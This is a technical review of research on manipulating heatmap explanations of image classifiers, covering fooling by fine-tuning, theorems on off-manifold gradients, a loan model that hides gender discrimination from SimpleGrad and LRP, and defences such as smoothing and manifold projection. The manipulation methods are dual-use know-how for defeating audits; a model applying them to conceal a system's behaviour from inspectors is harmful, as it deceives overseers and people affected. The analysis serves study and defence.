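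Fooling LRP affected the other methods more than fooling Grad-CAM did. Across the three kinds of Passive fooling, targeting LRP gave another method an FSR above 50 percent in eight of 18 cases, while targeting Grad-CAM did so in two. Active fooling of LRP on VGG19 also swapped 96.5 percent of the Grad-CAM maps for each class, but Active fooling of Grad-CAM left LRP almost unaffected on all three networks.

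Heo and colleagues attribute the transfer partly to all three methods using gradients in some form, and they leave the asymmetry to future research. The four-pixel classifier suggests one possible reason for the asymmetry. Changing its weights from (1, 4, 0, −1) to (3, 0, 0, 1) keeps the score for the picture (2, 1, 1, 0) at 6 but changes the LRP map from (2, 4, 0, 0) to (6, 0, 0, 0). The SimpleGrad map changes along with the weights. Grad-CAM uses only the average weight, which is still 1, so its map stays at (2, 1, 1, 0). Conversely, changing the black pixel's original weight from −1 to −9 makes the Grad-CAM map blank but does not change the LRP map.

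VGG19 also has a separate weight for each position of its last feature maps, so something similar could happen there. That would fit the Location results, in which targeting LRP changed most SimpleGrad maps but hardly any Grad-CAM maps. It can't be the whole explanation, because the Active fooling of LRP did change Grad-CAM on the same network.

A high FSR for an untargeted method shows transfer only if the unmanipulated model's maps rarely meet the criterion. Heo and colleagues don't report the FSR of the original models in their tables or in the appendix on thresholds, but the definition implies that it is 0 for two types of fooling. Without manipulation, the centre of a map doesn't move, so the Center-mass test value is 0. The Active test value is then the correlation between the two classes' original maps minus 1, which is never positive. For both types, all of the measured FSR therefore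 comes from the fine-tuning.

For Location and Top-k fooling, the original rate could be higher. A map would meet the Location criterion without manipulation if it already highlighted mainly the edge of the picture. In the table above, no SimpleGrad map on VGG19 or ResNet50 met the criterion when the manipulation targeted Grad-CAM. The original maps probably didn't meet it often either, so the rates of 66.8 and 81.1 percent after targeting LRP are good evidence of transfer. On DenseNet121, the SimpleGrad rate was high whichever method the manipulation targeted. Both manipulations may have transferred, or the network's SimpleGrad maps may have highlighted mainly the edge from the start.

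Heo and colleagues also suggest that Top-k fooling and VGG19 show more transfer than the others, but their Passive table doesn't support this. The average rate for untargeted methods is about 23 percent for Top-k fooling, compared with 34 percent for Location and 33 percent for Center-mass. It is also about 23 percent for VGG19, compared with 26 percent for ResNet50 and 41 percent for DenseNet121. These averages are only a rough guide, because the researchers advise comparing transfer only within one network and one type of fooling.

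### Noise in the weights and adversarial training

Adding a little random noise can expose some pictures altered to fool a classifier, because the alteration is fragile. Heo and colleagues tested whether adding random noise to a model's weights would also expose manipulation. They added it to the original ResNet50 and to the version with Location fooling of LRP. As they increased the noise, the accuracy of the two models fell similarly, and the FSR didn't change radically. They conclude that detecting or undoing the manipulation would not be simple.

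The result rules out one easy test, but it provides little evidence about more deliberate attempts. The reviewer who questioned Passive fooling asked whether the altered heatmaps would survive further fine-tuning on the original data with the original objective. Heo and colleagues' published paper doesn't report this experiment. Ordinary fine-tuning has no term that restores the old heatmaps, so the altered ones might persist. But the manipulation reduced accuracy somewhat, and training that recovers the accuracy could also move the weights back towards their old values. The answer matters in practice because many buyers fine-tune a downloaded model for their own task.

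Adversarial training did not prevent the manipulation. Heo and colleagues first trained a ResNet50 on pictures altered to mislead it. As expected, its accuracy fell on ordinary pictures and rose on altered ones. They then added Location fooling of Grad-CAM while continuing the adversarial training. Both accuracies held steady, and the highlighted areas in the Grad-CAM maps they show moved to the frame. They show only a few of these maps and report no FSR, so the result shows that the manipulation is possible but not how reliable it is.

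Two of the three reviewers became more favourable after the authors replied. One had leaned towards rejection, but new experiments in the reply resolved their concerns. The other, who had asked about further fine-tuning, raised the paper's score but still wanted stronger experiments. The reviewer who criticised the composites was unsure how easy the attack is and how widely it works, but accepted that the experiments show it is possible. Another question, discussed in a later section, was whether the manipulated models had also changed how they reach their decisions.

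### Newer networks and other uses

Piland and colleagues partially replicated this result on more networks. They fine-tuned a DenseNet-121, a ResNet-50, an Inception-v3 and a ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional design, for one pass through the data. Their target map is again a frame, but they chose its width to make the result less conspicuous. On a 7 by 7 grid, 28 of the 49 positions have a value of 1. The map's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is, is ln 28, or about 3.33. Heatmaps from some networks trained with human guidance about where to look have a similar average entropy of 3.35. A check for unusually concentrated or diffuse heatmaps would therefore probably not flag the manipulated ones, although the frame itself would still be visible.

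They also trained DenseNets to detect fake irises, a seven-class task, using either human guidance or the frame as the target. They report that the frame misleads Grad-CAM without reducing the models' performance.

The ImageNet results support the finding that fine-tuning can alter Grad-CAM on other networks, but they can't confirm the earlier success rates. Piland and colleagues rescale the heatmaps made for 5,000 pictures before and after fine-tuning, then compute the mean squared difference between them. This measures how much the maps changed, whereas the FSR for Location fooling measures how close they came to the frame. Some of the change could also come from the extra training itself, and a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning would show whether it does.

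Other researchers have applied the same idea to different targets. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* manipulates feature visualisations, images that show what a part of the network responds to, and visual circuits, which describe how such parts work together. Fang and Choromanska trained networks whose Grad-CAM and SimpleGrad maps change only when the picture contains a particular marker.

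Heo et al. and Piland et al. manipulated only convolutional image classifiers, so their results don't show how well the manipulation works on vision transformers. Grad-CAM has many versions for vision transformers, and a manipulation aimed at one might not change the heatmaps from the others.

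## Why models with the same predictions can have different heatmaps

Heo and colleagues showed that retraining can change a network's heatmaps while barely changing its accuracy. This is possible because a heatmap depends on more than the predictions. A SimpleGrad map depends on how the score would change for slightly different pictures, which may never occur in practice. Grad-CAM and LRP maps also depend on the steps by which the network computes the score. A developer can change either of these without changing any prediction a user will see.

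### Two pixels that are always equal

Suppose pixels 2 and 3 have the same brightness in every picture the four-pixel classifier will receive, as they do in (2, 1, 1, 0). Changing the weights from (1, 4, 0, −1) to (1, 0, 4, −1) then leaves the score of each picture unchanged, so no test on such pictures can distinguish the two classifiers. But the SimpleGrad map equals the weights, so it changes with them. For the picture (2, 1, 1, 0), the map from LRP's basic rule changes from (2, 4, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 4, 0). Both methods now assign zero to pixel 2, which they previously ranked first. Grad-CAM uses only the average weight, which is still 1, so its map stays at (2, 1, 1, 0).

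The new weights add $-4(x_2-x_3)$ to the score. This term is zero whenever the two pixels are equal, as is any other multiple of $x_2-x_3$. Adding $1000(x_2-x_3)$ to the original score instead, for example, gives the weights (1, 1004, −1000, −1). The weights of pixels 2 and 3 must still add up to 4, because the brightness the two pixels share varies from picture to picture in the data.

The classifiers' scores differ only on pictures that break the pattern. For example, the original classifier gives (2, 1, 0, 0) a score of 6, and the altered classifier gives it a score of 2.

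### The theorem

In this example, pictures have four pixels but can vary in only three independent ways. Anders and colleagues prove a general version for data that lie on a manifold, a smooth and possibly curved surface that can have any number of dimensions. If $D$ is the number of pixel values and $d$ the dimension of the manifold, their argument has five steps:

1. All the pictures that matter lie on a manifold $S$, and $d$ is much smaller than $D$.
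2. Accuracy and loss depend only on the scores of pictures on $S$. Two models with the same scores there get the same result on every training and test set.
3. These scores determine how the score changes along the manifold, which gives $d$ of the $D$ derivatives. They say nothing about directions that lead off the manifold.
4. Someone can therefore choose the other $D-d$ derivatives to match any target map.
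5. If all values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, each of the $d$ remaining derivatives adds at most 1 to the total squared error. Dividing by $D$ gives a mean squared error of at most $d/D$.

The theorem states that for any classifier $g$ with bounded derivatives and any target map $h^t$, there is another classifier $\tilde g$ such that

$$\tilde g(x)=g(x)\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(h_{\tilde g,i}(x)-h^t_i(x)\big)^2\le\frac{d}{D}\quad\text{for every }x\in S$$

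where $h_{\tilde g}$ is the heatmap of the new classifier.

The proof constructs the new score in the same way as the four-pixel example. Near each picture, it uses coordinates $u_1,\dots,u_D$. The first $d$ run along the manifold, and the others are zero on it. The proof adds $\sum_{i>d}v_iu_i$ to the old score. This sum is zero on the manifold, but its slope in each direction $i>d$ is $v_i$, which can have any value. The rest of the proof joins these local pieces into one smooth function.

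Anders and colleagues give proofs for SimpleGrad, gradient times input and LRP with the epsilon rule. For gradient times input, they may have to shift the data first, because an input value of zero always gets zero relevance. The LRP proof has a gap, because LRP needs a particular network and the theorem provides only a smooth function, without showing that a ReLU network can compute it. The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM or the z-plus rule.

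The bound can also be misleading, because the proof measures the maps in directions along and off the manifold rather than pixel by pixel. Suppose the pictures differ only in overall brightness, so $d=1$. The scores then determine the sum of all the derivatives. If that sum is zero, no model with the same scores can have a SimpleGrad map with the same positive value at every pixel. The theorem still holds for this target, but only because the proof scales the target's values down so far that a blank map would also meet the bound. This problem hardly matters for a target unrelated to the data, since only about $\sqrt{d/D}$ of its length lies along the manifold.

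### Do pictures lie on a low-dimensional manifold?

The first step is an assumption about data that researchers can test only indirectly. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimated $d$ from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. The ranges in the table come from using different numbers of neighbours.

| Data set | Pixel values (D) | Estimated d | d/D |
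|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7–13 | 0.9–1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 | 0.4–0.8% |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 | 0.02–0.03% |

Pope and colleagues tested the estimator on pictures from a generator with ten adjustable inputs, and the estimates were around ten. They still call the manifold hypothesis controversial and acknowledge that nobody can be sure a real data set resembles a sample from a manifold.

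The estimates also vary with the method. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compared eight estimators on MNIST pictures of the digit 1, and the results ranged from about 8 to 85. There may also be no single value of $d$ for a data set. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022), the estimates differed widely between classes for most data sets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. According to the same paper, its estimator underestimates $d$ when there are few pictures.

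None of this changes the conclusion for large photographs. Even if the true dimension of ImageNet were a hundred times the highest estimate in the table, $d/D$ would still be below 3 percent. The premise is weaker for very small pictures. For Fashion-MNIST pictures reduced to 12 by 12 pixels, *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) estimates a dimension of about 40, which is 28 percent of their 144 values.

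### What training does in the other directions

The third step is about what the data require, but a trained network has some gradient in every direction. If training starts from random weights, part of that gradient may come from those weights. In the four-pixel example, pixels 2 and 3 are always equal, so ordinary gradient descent changes their weights by the same amount and the difference between the weights stays fixed. Training can lead to (1, 4, 0, −1) if these two weights start at 2 and −2, and to (1, 0, 4, −1) if they start at −2 and 2.

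Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that the same thing happens in a network with one hidden layer. They assume that the data lie on a flat manifold and that training adjusts only the first layer. The parts of the weights that point off the manifold then keep their random starting values. With high probability, the part of the gradient that points off the manifold has a length of at least

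$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}\cdot\frac{D-d}{2D}}$$

where $k$ of the $m$ hidden neurons are on. If half of them are on and $d$ is small, this is about 0.5.

Melamed and colleagues show that a developer can reduce this leftover gradient by using smaller starting weights or penalizing large weights. In the four-pixel example, such a penalty would pull the weights of pixels 2 and 3 towards each other, giving both pixels about the same value. Noise in the data can have a similar effect, according to *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (2022), because noisy pictures lie slightly off the manifold and give training some information about those directions.

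In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured how much of a trained network's gradient lies along the manifold. They generated digit pictures of 32 by 32 pixels from ten variables, so they knew the manifold exactly. The part of the gradient along the manifold had, on average, 0.31 times the length of the whole gradient, compared with about 0.1 for a random direction. An ordinary network's gradient therefore lies along the manifold more than a random direction does, but around 90 percent of its squared length still points off the manifold. Adversarial training raised the average ratio to 0.68.

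High accuracy doesn't guarantee this alignment. During training, the share of the gradient along the manifold first rose and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Bordt and colleagues also construct a classification problem that a network solves without errors, although its gradient points entirely off the manifold for nearly half of the data.

These findings concern networks that nobody has manipulated. Training with penalties and noise makes their heatmaps less arbitrary, but someone who wants a particular heatmap can train a network without the penalties or noise.

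### A loan classifier

Anders and colleagues illustrate the flat case with a bank that discriminates against women. Its classifier gives gender (1 for men, −1 for women) a weight of 0.9 and income (scaled from 0 to 1) a weight of 0.1. The SimpleGrad map is (0.9, 0.1), which reveals the discrimination.

The bank now includes the applicant's taxes as a third input. Taxes are always 0.4 times income, so the bank can add $1000\,(0.4\,x_{\text{income}}-x_{\text{taxes}})$ to the score without changing any decision. The table shows the result for a man with an income of 0.5 and taxes of 0.2. Gradient times input and LRP's basic rule give the same values here because the score is a weighted sum.

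| | Gender | Income | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight (SimpleGrad) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| New weight (SimpleGrad) | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1000 |
| Original contribution (LRP) | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 |
| New contribution (LRP) | 0.9 | 200.05 | −200 |

After rescaling, the bar for gender is almost invisible in a chart. A careful reader could notice that the contributions of income and taxes nearly cancel, leaving 0.05, unless the chart shows absolute values.

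The altered classifier is also very sensitive to inputs that break the pattern. Reporting taxes of 0.201 instead of 0.2 lowers the score by 1, which is more than the man's gender contributes. Anders and colleagues call the example oversimplified. They first tried the method on two real credit data sets, but the licences prevented them from publishing the results, so the published version uses artificial applicants.

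### From existence to a trained network

For a deep network and a curved manifold, the theorem guarantees that a suitable function exists but gives no way to find its weights. Anders and colleagues therefore train the manipulated model by minimising

$$\sum_{x}\|g(x)-\tilde g(x)\|^2+\gamma\sum_{x}\|h_{\tilde g}(x)-h^t\|^2$$

over the training pictures. The first term keeps the outputs close to the original model's, and the second pulls every heatmap towards the same target, an image of the number 42. They used a VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 and smaller convolutional networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

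On test images, the manipulated maps had an SSIM of about 0.8 with the target for SimpleGrad, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LRP. The paper reports that accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent, but its appendix supports this for only two of the three data sets. The table below gives the accuracies in percent.

| Targeted method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 98.97 | 94.72 | 92.47 |
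| SimpleGrad | 98.84 | 94.58 | 91.77 |
| Gradient times input | 98.96 | 94.48 | 91.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 98.95 | 94.65 | 91.62 |
| LRP | 98.95 | 94.68 | 92.08 |

On CIFAR-10 the loss was still small, between 0.4 and 0.9 points, but the predictions were not identical, unlike those in the theorem. The pictures in all three data sets measure at most 32 by 32 pixels, so the experiments don't show how closely a network for large photographs could match a target.

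They also don't prove that the geometry is the whole explanation, because a manipulated network could have changed slightly on the manifold as well. There is some evidence that most of the change was off the manifold, since the original and manipulated maps looked similar after removal of the components pointing off it. The link to the theorem is looser for LRP because the experiments used the z-plus rule in every layer after the first.

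### Changing the network but not the score

A second kind of change leaves the score the same for every possible picture, so it needs no assumption about the data. For example, we can give the original four-pixel classifier a second feature map that is always (0, 0, 0, 10), with a weight of 100 at each position, and add a bias of −1000 to the score. The new map adds 100 × 10 = 1000 and the bias subtracts it, so the score is still 6.

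Grad-CAM multiplies the first map by its average weight of 1 and the second by 100. The sum is (2, 1, 1, 1000), so after rescaling, the heatmap marks only the black fourth pixel.

SimpleGrad's heatmap can't change, because it depends only on how the score varies with the pixels. Under LRP's basic rule, the new feature map receives a relevance of 1000 but passes none of it to the pixels, because no pixel influences it. The pixels keep (2, 4, 0, 0). If the bias is left out of the denominator, the pixels get much smaller values in the same proportions.

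| Method | Original | Weights of pixels 2 and 3 swapped | Constant feature map added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleGrad | (1, 4, 0, −1) | (1, 0, 4, −1) | (1, 4, 0, −1) |
| LRP, basic rule | (2, 4, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 4, 0) | (2, 4, 0, 0) |
| Grad-CAM | (2, 1, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 1, 1000) |

A heatmap that the table shows as unaffected by these two changes may still be affected by others. For example, the earlier change of pixel 4's weight to −9 still blanks the Grad-CAM map, and it doesn't change any scores if that pixel is always black. The constant feature map leaves the LRP heatmap unchanged only if LRP continues to the pixels. An LRP map that stops at the last convolutional layer, like most of those in Heo and colleagues' experiments, would show the 1000.

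Viering and colleagues made this kind of change to a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. They added a 513th feature map to the 512 in the last convolutional layer, gave it large weights in the next layer, and adjusted the biases there to cancel its effect. In one version the new map had the same value everywhere, and in another it contained a smiley. They scaled every map to a maximum of 1, then compared the Grad-CAM maps with these targets using L1 distance, which is based on the absolute differences between values.

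| Network | Accuracy | Distance to the target map |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.71592 | – |
| Constant map | 0.71594 | 0.005 |
| Smiley | 0.71594 | 0.011 |
| Map that varies with the picture | 0.71592 | 0.059 |

The difference of 0.00002 is one picture out of 50,000. The scores are identical in theory, and Viering and colleagues attribute the difference to rounding errors. The results cover only the class that the network predicted. For other classes, the new feature map could have a negative weight, which would make the heatmap blank.

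A user would soon notice that every picture has the same heatmap, so the third version fills the new feature map with the output of a small random network that takes the picture as input. The bias can't cancel a map that changes with each picture, so a new connection instead adds a number between 0 and 0.01 to every class score. As the values in the feature map rise, this number repeatedly climbs with a slope of 100 and drops back to 0. The steep slope makes Grad-CAM give the feature map a large weight, although the scores barely change. Another variant changes the heatmaps only when the picture contains a particular marker.

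All of these versions change the network's architecture, so anyone who inspects the code could find the extra parts. Viering and colleagues expected that an attacker could hide these parts in the unused capacity of an ordinary network. Heo and colleagues altered Grad-CAM maps by fine-tuning the network without changing its architecture, though less precisely.

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two networks with the same output for every input should get the same explanation. SimpleGrad meets this requirement, but Grad-CAM and LRP don't. LRP's z-plus rule, for example, divides the score differently for two networks that compute the larger of two inputs in different ways. Even a method that meets the requirement can give different heatmaps after the first kind of change, where the networks agree only on the data.

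### Adding the same function to every class score

A third way to change a model without changing its predictions is to add the same amount to every class score, since this leaves the softmax output unchanged. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* objects to class scores for this reason. Adding five times pixel 3 to every score, which changed the SimpleGrad map earlier, also changes the LRP map from (2, 4, 0, 0) to (2, 4, 5, 0). The Grad-CAM map only grows by a constant factor, because the example has a single feature map.

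Grad-CAM heatmaps can also be altered in a real network without changing its predictions. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, added up all the activations in the top left corner of a VGG19's last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every class score. This doesn't change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. In the few examples shown, the Grad-CAM maps computed from the scores moved to the top left corner, whichever class they explained, while those computed from the probabilities stayed the same. Lerma and Lucas say that the argument extends to LRP, which they didn't test.

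They also point out that further training wouldn't remove the added term. The loss depends on the probabilities, so its derivative with respect to the term is zero. For this manipulation, that answers the question a reviewer asked Heo and colleagues about fine-tuning.

Explaining the probabilities removes this freedom, but others remain. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* gives the example of adding a small, rapidly oscillating wave, $\varepsilon\sin(mx)$, to the loss. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $m=10{,}000$, the wave changes the loss by at most 0.001 per pixel but can change each derivative by up to 10. The third version of the altered VGG-16 uses the same trick.

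Although gradients can be arbitrary, those of ordinary networks often trace the object. The same paper suggests that this is because the scores also contain a rough model of what pictures of each class look like, which the gradients reflect. To test this, the researchers trained ResNets on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra loss term that made this implicit model either better or worse. The gradients became clearer when the implicit model improved and noisier when it got worse. Improving the implicit model also reduced classification accuracy from 78.0 to 72.2 percent, so a clearer map didn't indicate a better classifier.

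### Shifting the pixel values

Finally, models with the same predictions can differ in how their input pictures are encoded. If a developer adds a fixed pattern $m$ to every picture, they can cancel its effect by changing the bias of each first-layer neuron from $b$ to $b-w^Tm$, where $w$ is the neuron's weights. The later layers and the prediction then stay the same. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* used this to put a drawing of a cat into the heatmap of a handwritten digit. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the shifted picture $x+m$, so the paper used an $m$ that made the product equal to the drawing, and limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel to keep the digit visible. The cat appeared in the maps of gradient times input, integrated gradients and LRP.

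As before, the SimpleGrad map stays the same. The Grad-CAM map does too, because the shift has disappeared before the last convolutional layer. Whether the LRP map changes depends on the rule used in the first layer. The basic rule uses the pixel values themselves, so its map changes. The map stays the same under the flat rule, which ignores pixel values, and under the rule for bounded pixels, which measures each pixel from its lowest or highest possible value, because these limits shift by the same amount as the pixel.

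The network's biases must also be able to cancel the cat drawing. The experiment used a fully connected network, so every neuron had its own bias. In a convolutional layer, all positions of a filter share one bias, which can cancel a uniform change in brightness but not a drawing. Normalising the pictures before computing the heatmap can undo a known shift, but the developer who supplies the model often supplies the normalisation as well.

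## Defences and how they fare against an attacker who knows them

Some defences change the heatmap calculation and leave the classifier alone, while others change the classifier's training. Protective training can help an honest developer whose users may receive altered pictures, but it can't stop a dishonest developer, who can train the model another way.

A defence may also work only until attackers learn about it. A picture altered to fool SimpleGrad may not fool a modified version of SimpleGrad, but an attacker who knows about the modification can search for an alteration that fools the modified version. The informative test is therefore an attack on the defended heatmap.

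### Smoothing the heatmap

SmoothGrad makes $N$ copies of a picture, adds different random noise $\epsilon_i$ to each, and averages their SimpleGrad maps:

$$h(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla S_c(x-\epsilon_i)$$

Smilkov and colleagues proposed SmoothGrad to make heatmaps less noisy. Dombrowski and colleagues use it as a defence against altered pictures, along with their own method, beta smoothing. Beta smoothing replaces every ReLU with a softplus function that has a small $\beta$ when computing the heatmap, while the original ReLU network still makes the prediction. They find that a $\beta$ of about 1 works well, whereas their attacks used values of 10 or more to stay close to the real network.

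For a network with a single neuron, $S(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w^Tx)$, they prove that the two methods are equivalent. The gradient is $w$ when the neuron is on and zero when it is off. With unlimited copies, SmoothGrad therefore gives $w$ times the share of noisy copies that switch the neuron on. Beta smoothing gives $w$ times the slope of the softplus function, which also lies between 0 and 1. The share and the slope are equal if the noise in the direction of $w$ has the density

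$$p_\beta(\epsilon)=\frac{\beta}{\left(e^{\beta\epsilon/2}+e^{-\beta\epsilon/2}\right)^2}$$

and the softplus function has the parameter $\beta/\|w\|$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla S(x-\epsilon)\big]=\nabla\,\mathrm{softplus}_{\beta/\|w\|}(w^Tx)$$

This density is close to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about $1.74/\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ corresponds to stronger noise. The theorem doesn't cover deeper networks, but Dombrowski and colleagues observe that the two methods produce similar-looking maps for those as well.

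The earlier score $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ shows both the benefit and the risk. The table gives the map's value for pixel 1, and the value for pixel 2 is always its negative.

| Method | (0.51, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.51) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleGrad | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.1 | 1.58 | 1.42 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| Beta smoothing, β = 10 | 1.57 | 1.43 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
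| Beta smoothing, β = 1 | 1.51 | 1.49 | 2.19 | 0.81 |

The first two pictures are almost identical, and moderate smoothing makes their heatmaps almost identical too. It preserves the difference between the heatmaps of the last two pictures, which really are different. With $\beta=1$, part of that difference disappears. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the slope of every neuron approaches a value that is the same for all pictures, so their heatmaps approach the same map. No change to the picture could alter such a map, but it would be useless as an explanation.

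Dombrowski and colleagues also note that with a small $\beta$, SimpleGrad maps become more like the maps from guided backpropagation and LRP's z-plus rule. Maps from both methods change little when the upper layers are randomised, and z-plus maps hardly depend on the class. Smoothed maps may therefore be stable partly because they are less specific. Repeating the randomisation tests on smoothed maps would help settle this.

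In the first experiment, the attacker didn't know about the defence. Lowering $\beta$ brought back the original heatmap for all six methods in the study, and increasing the noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect.

The researchers then attacked the smoothed maps directly, with 100 targeted attacks per method. In most runs, the altered SimpleGrad and LRP maps resembled their targets less than they did without smoothing, although the attacks changed the pictures as much or more. SmoothGrad and beta smoothing did about equally well. The paper gives these results only as graphs.

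The attacks on the smoothed maps may have been too short. Five of the six attacks on unsmoothed maps ran for 1,500 steps, but only one of the six on beta-smoothed maps did, and the others stopped after 500 or 200. The shorter attacks may have stopped improving by then, but the paper doesn't show whether more steps would have brought the maps closer to their targets.

Beta smoothing takes much less compute than SmoothGrad because it needs only one forward and one backward pass. SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy of the input, and it typically uses 10 to 50 copies.

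Neither method is a general defence against an altered model. The loan classifier described earlier has the same gradient, (0.9, 400.1, −1000), for every applicant, so averaging it over noisy copies of the input changes nothing. The classifier also has no ReLU to replace.

Heo and colleagues found that SmoothGrad made a deep network harder to manipulate. They fine-tuned a VGG19 with Location fooling aimed at SimpleGrad and checked its SmoothGrad maps during training. By the time these maps looked convincingly altered, the network had lost around 10 points of top-5 accuracy, compared with a largest loss of 1.6 points in their main experiments. They conclude that methods that combine gradients from many points are much harder to fool.

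The fine-tuning in this trial targeted SimpleGrad, so an attacker who put the SmoothGrad maps into the penalty might have lost less accuracy. The paper also doesn't report how much accuracy would have been lost by altering the plain SimpleGrad maps to the same degree, so some of the loss may have nothing to do with smoothing. Integrated gradients is a counterexample to the general conclusion. It also averages many gradients, but Anders and colleagues manipulated it on CIFAR-10 while losing less than one point of accuracy, though with much smaller pictures.

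### Projecting the heatmap onto the data manifold

If all real pictures lie on a low-dimensional manifold, the scores of those pictures determine the gradient only in directions along it. Anders and colleagues therefore remove the rest. If $P$ is the projection onto the directions along the manifold at picture $x$, the defended map is

$$\hat h(x)=P\,h(x)$$

They call this a tangent-space-projected explanation. If two models have exactly the same scores everywhere on the manifold, their projected SimpleGrad maps are identical.

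In the four-pixel example, where pixels 2 and 3 are always equal, the projection replaces their two values with the average. The original map (1, 4, 0, −1), the swapped map (1, 0, 4, −1) and the extreme map (1, 1004, −1000, −1) all become (1, 2, 2, −1). In the loan example, the projected maps for the original and manipulated classifiers are both (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) for gender, income and taxes, so the discrimination is visible again.

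The projection also removes true information. The original four-pixel classifier used pixel 2 and ignored pixel 3, but the projected map gives them the same value. The projected map measures sensitivity to changes that occur in real data, a reasonable measure for an audit, but someone debugging the network may need to know which of the two pixels it uses.

In practice nobody knows $P$, so Anders and colleagues estimate it in one of two ways:

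- The hyperplane method finds the picture's nearest neighbours in the training set and fits a flat surface through them. The researchers used it for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with a surface of 30 dimensions.
- The autoencoder method trains a network to compress pictures into a short code and reconstruct them. The directions in which the reconstruction changes most when the code changes serve as the directions along the manifold.

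The hyperplane method failed on CIFAR-10 because a photograph's nearest neighbours in that data set aren't slight variations of it. The autoencoder method took about 48 hours on four Tesla P100 graphics processors. Anders and colleagues say the estimation takes a lot of computation and is challenging for large data sets such as ImageNet. They prove that a perfect autoencoder would give the right directions, but they have no such proof for a real one.

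When the manipulation targeted the ordinary maps, the projected maps of the original and manipulated networks looked similar. The researchers then trained networks to make the projected maps resemble the number 42. The resulting maps resembled the 42 much less than ordinary maps did after the ordinary attack. On Fashion-MNIST, this remained true when they more than doubled the weight of the heatmap term in the training objective.

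Similarity to the 42 is a lenient test of the defence, however. A projected map can vary in only 30 of the 784 dimensions of a Fashion-MNIST picture. A target unrelated to the data has only about a fifth of its length in those dimensions, so a projected map can't come close to it. An attacker may only want to hide the region that the network uses, so a better test would be to compare the projected maps before and after such an attack.

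The guarantee also requires the scores to be exactly equal, but a trained copy matches the original's scores only approximately. If an attacker added the previous section's small, rapid wave along the manifold, the scores would barely change, but the gradient could change a lot, and the projection would keep that change. Training an ordinary network to produce such a wave may be difficult, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

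This defence is for altered models, and Anders and colleagues didn't test it on altered pictures. They define it for SimpleGrad, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LRP, but not for Grad-CAM. An auditor also needs representative pictures from a source the developer doesn't control, because the estimate of $P$ depends on them.

### Averaging several methods

Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, propose averaging the heatmaps of several methods. If an attack alters only one of three equally weighted maps, two thirds of the average still comes from unaltered maps. Rieger and Hansen report that the defence holds even against an attacker who knows the weights and the methods in the average.

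Averaging heatmaps from different methods protects less when a manipulation aimed at one method also alters the others. When Heo and colleagues applied Location fooling to LRP on a ResNet50, most SimpleGrad maps changed too, so an average of the three methods would often have included at least two altered maps. Location fooling of Grad-CAM on the same network hardly affected the other two methods, so averaging should have helped.

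The four-pixel classifier shows how an average can fail. The table shows maps from before and after the developer swaps the weights of pixels 2 and 3. Each map is rescaled so that its absolute values add up to one.

| Average of SimpleGrad, LRP and Grad-CAM | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.08 | −0.06 |
| Swapped weights | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.53 | −0.06 |

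Grad-CAM doesn't react to the swap, but the other two methods do, so the average moves from pixel 2 to pixel 3.

An attacker can also target several methods at once. Anders and colleagues report that a single manipulated network altered SimpleGrad, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although their appendix lists a separate accuracy for each method. All three depend on the same gradients, so an average of less closely related methods should be harder to manipulate. One set of weights would have to produce the desired result in several different calculations.

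Averaging heatmaps takes as much computation as running all the methods separately. The average is also harder to interpret, because SimpleGrad measures sensitivity and LRP measures contribution, and an average of the two measures neither. If the separate maps are available, a sudden disagreement between them may be a useful warning of manipulation, but these methods often disagree on ordinary models too.

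### Training for stable heatmaps

Developers can also train a network so that small changes to the picture have less effect on its gradient. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* derives a simple limit for a single neuron with a smooth activation function $H$, whose score is $S(x)=H(w^Tx)$:

$$\|\nabla S(x')-\nabla S(x)\|\le\max|H''|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x'-x\|$$

For softplus, the largest second derivative is $\beta/4$. Smaller weights and a more gently bending activation function both make the limit tighter.

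*Towards robust explanations for deep neural networks* (2022), by Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, recommends reducing the curvature of the whole network, since curvature allows a small change to the picture to change the gradient's direction. The recommended methods are penalising large weights, using smoother activation functions, and penalising the size of the matrix of second derivatives.

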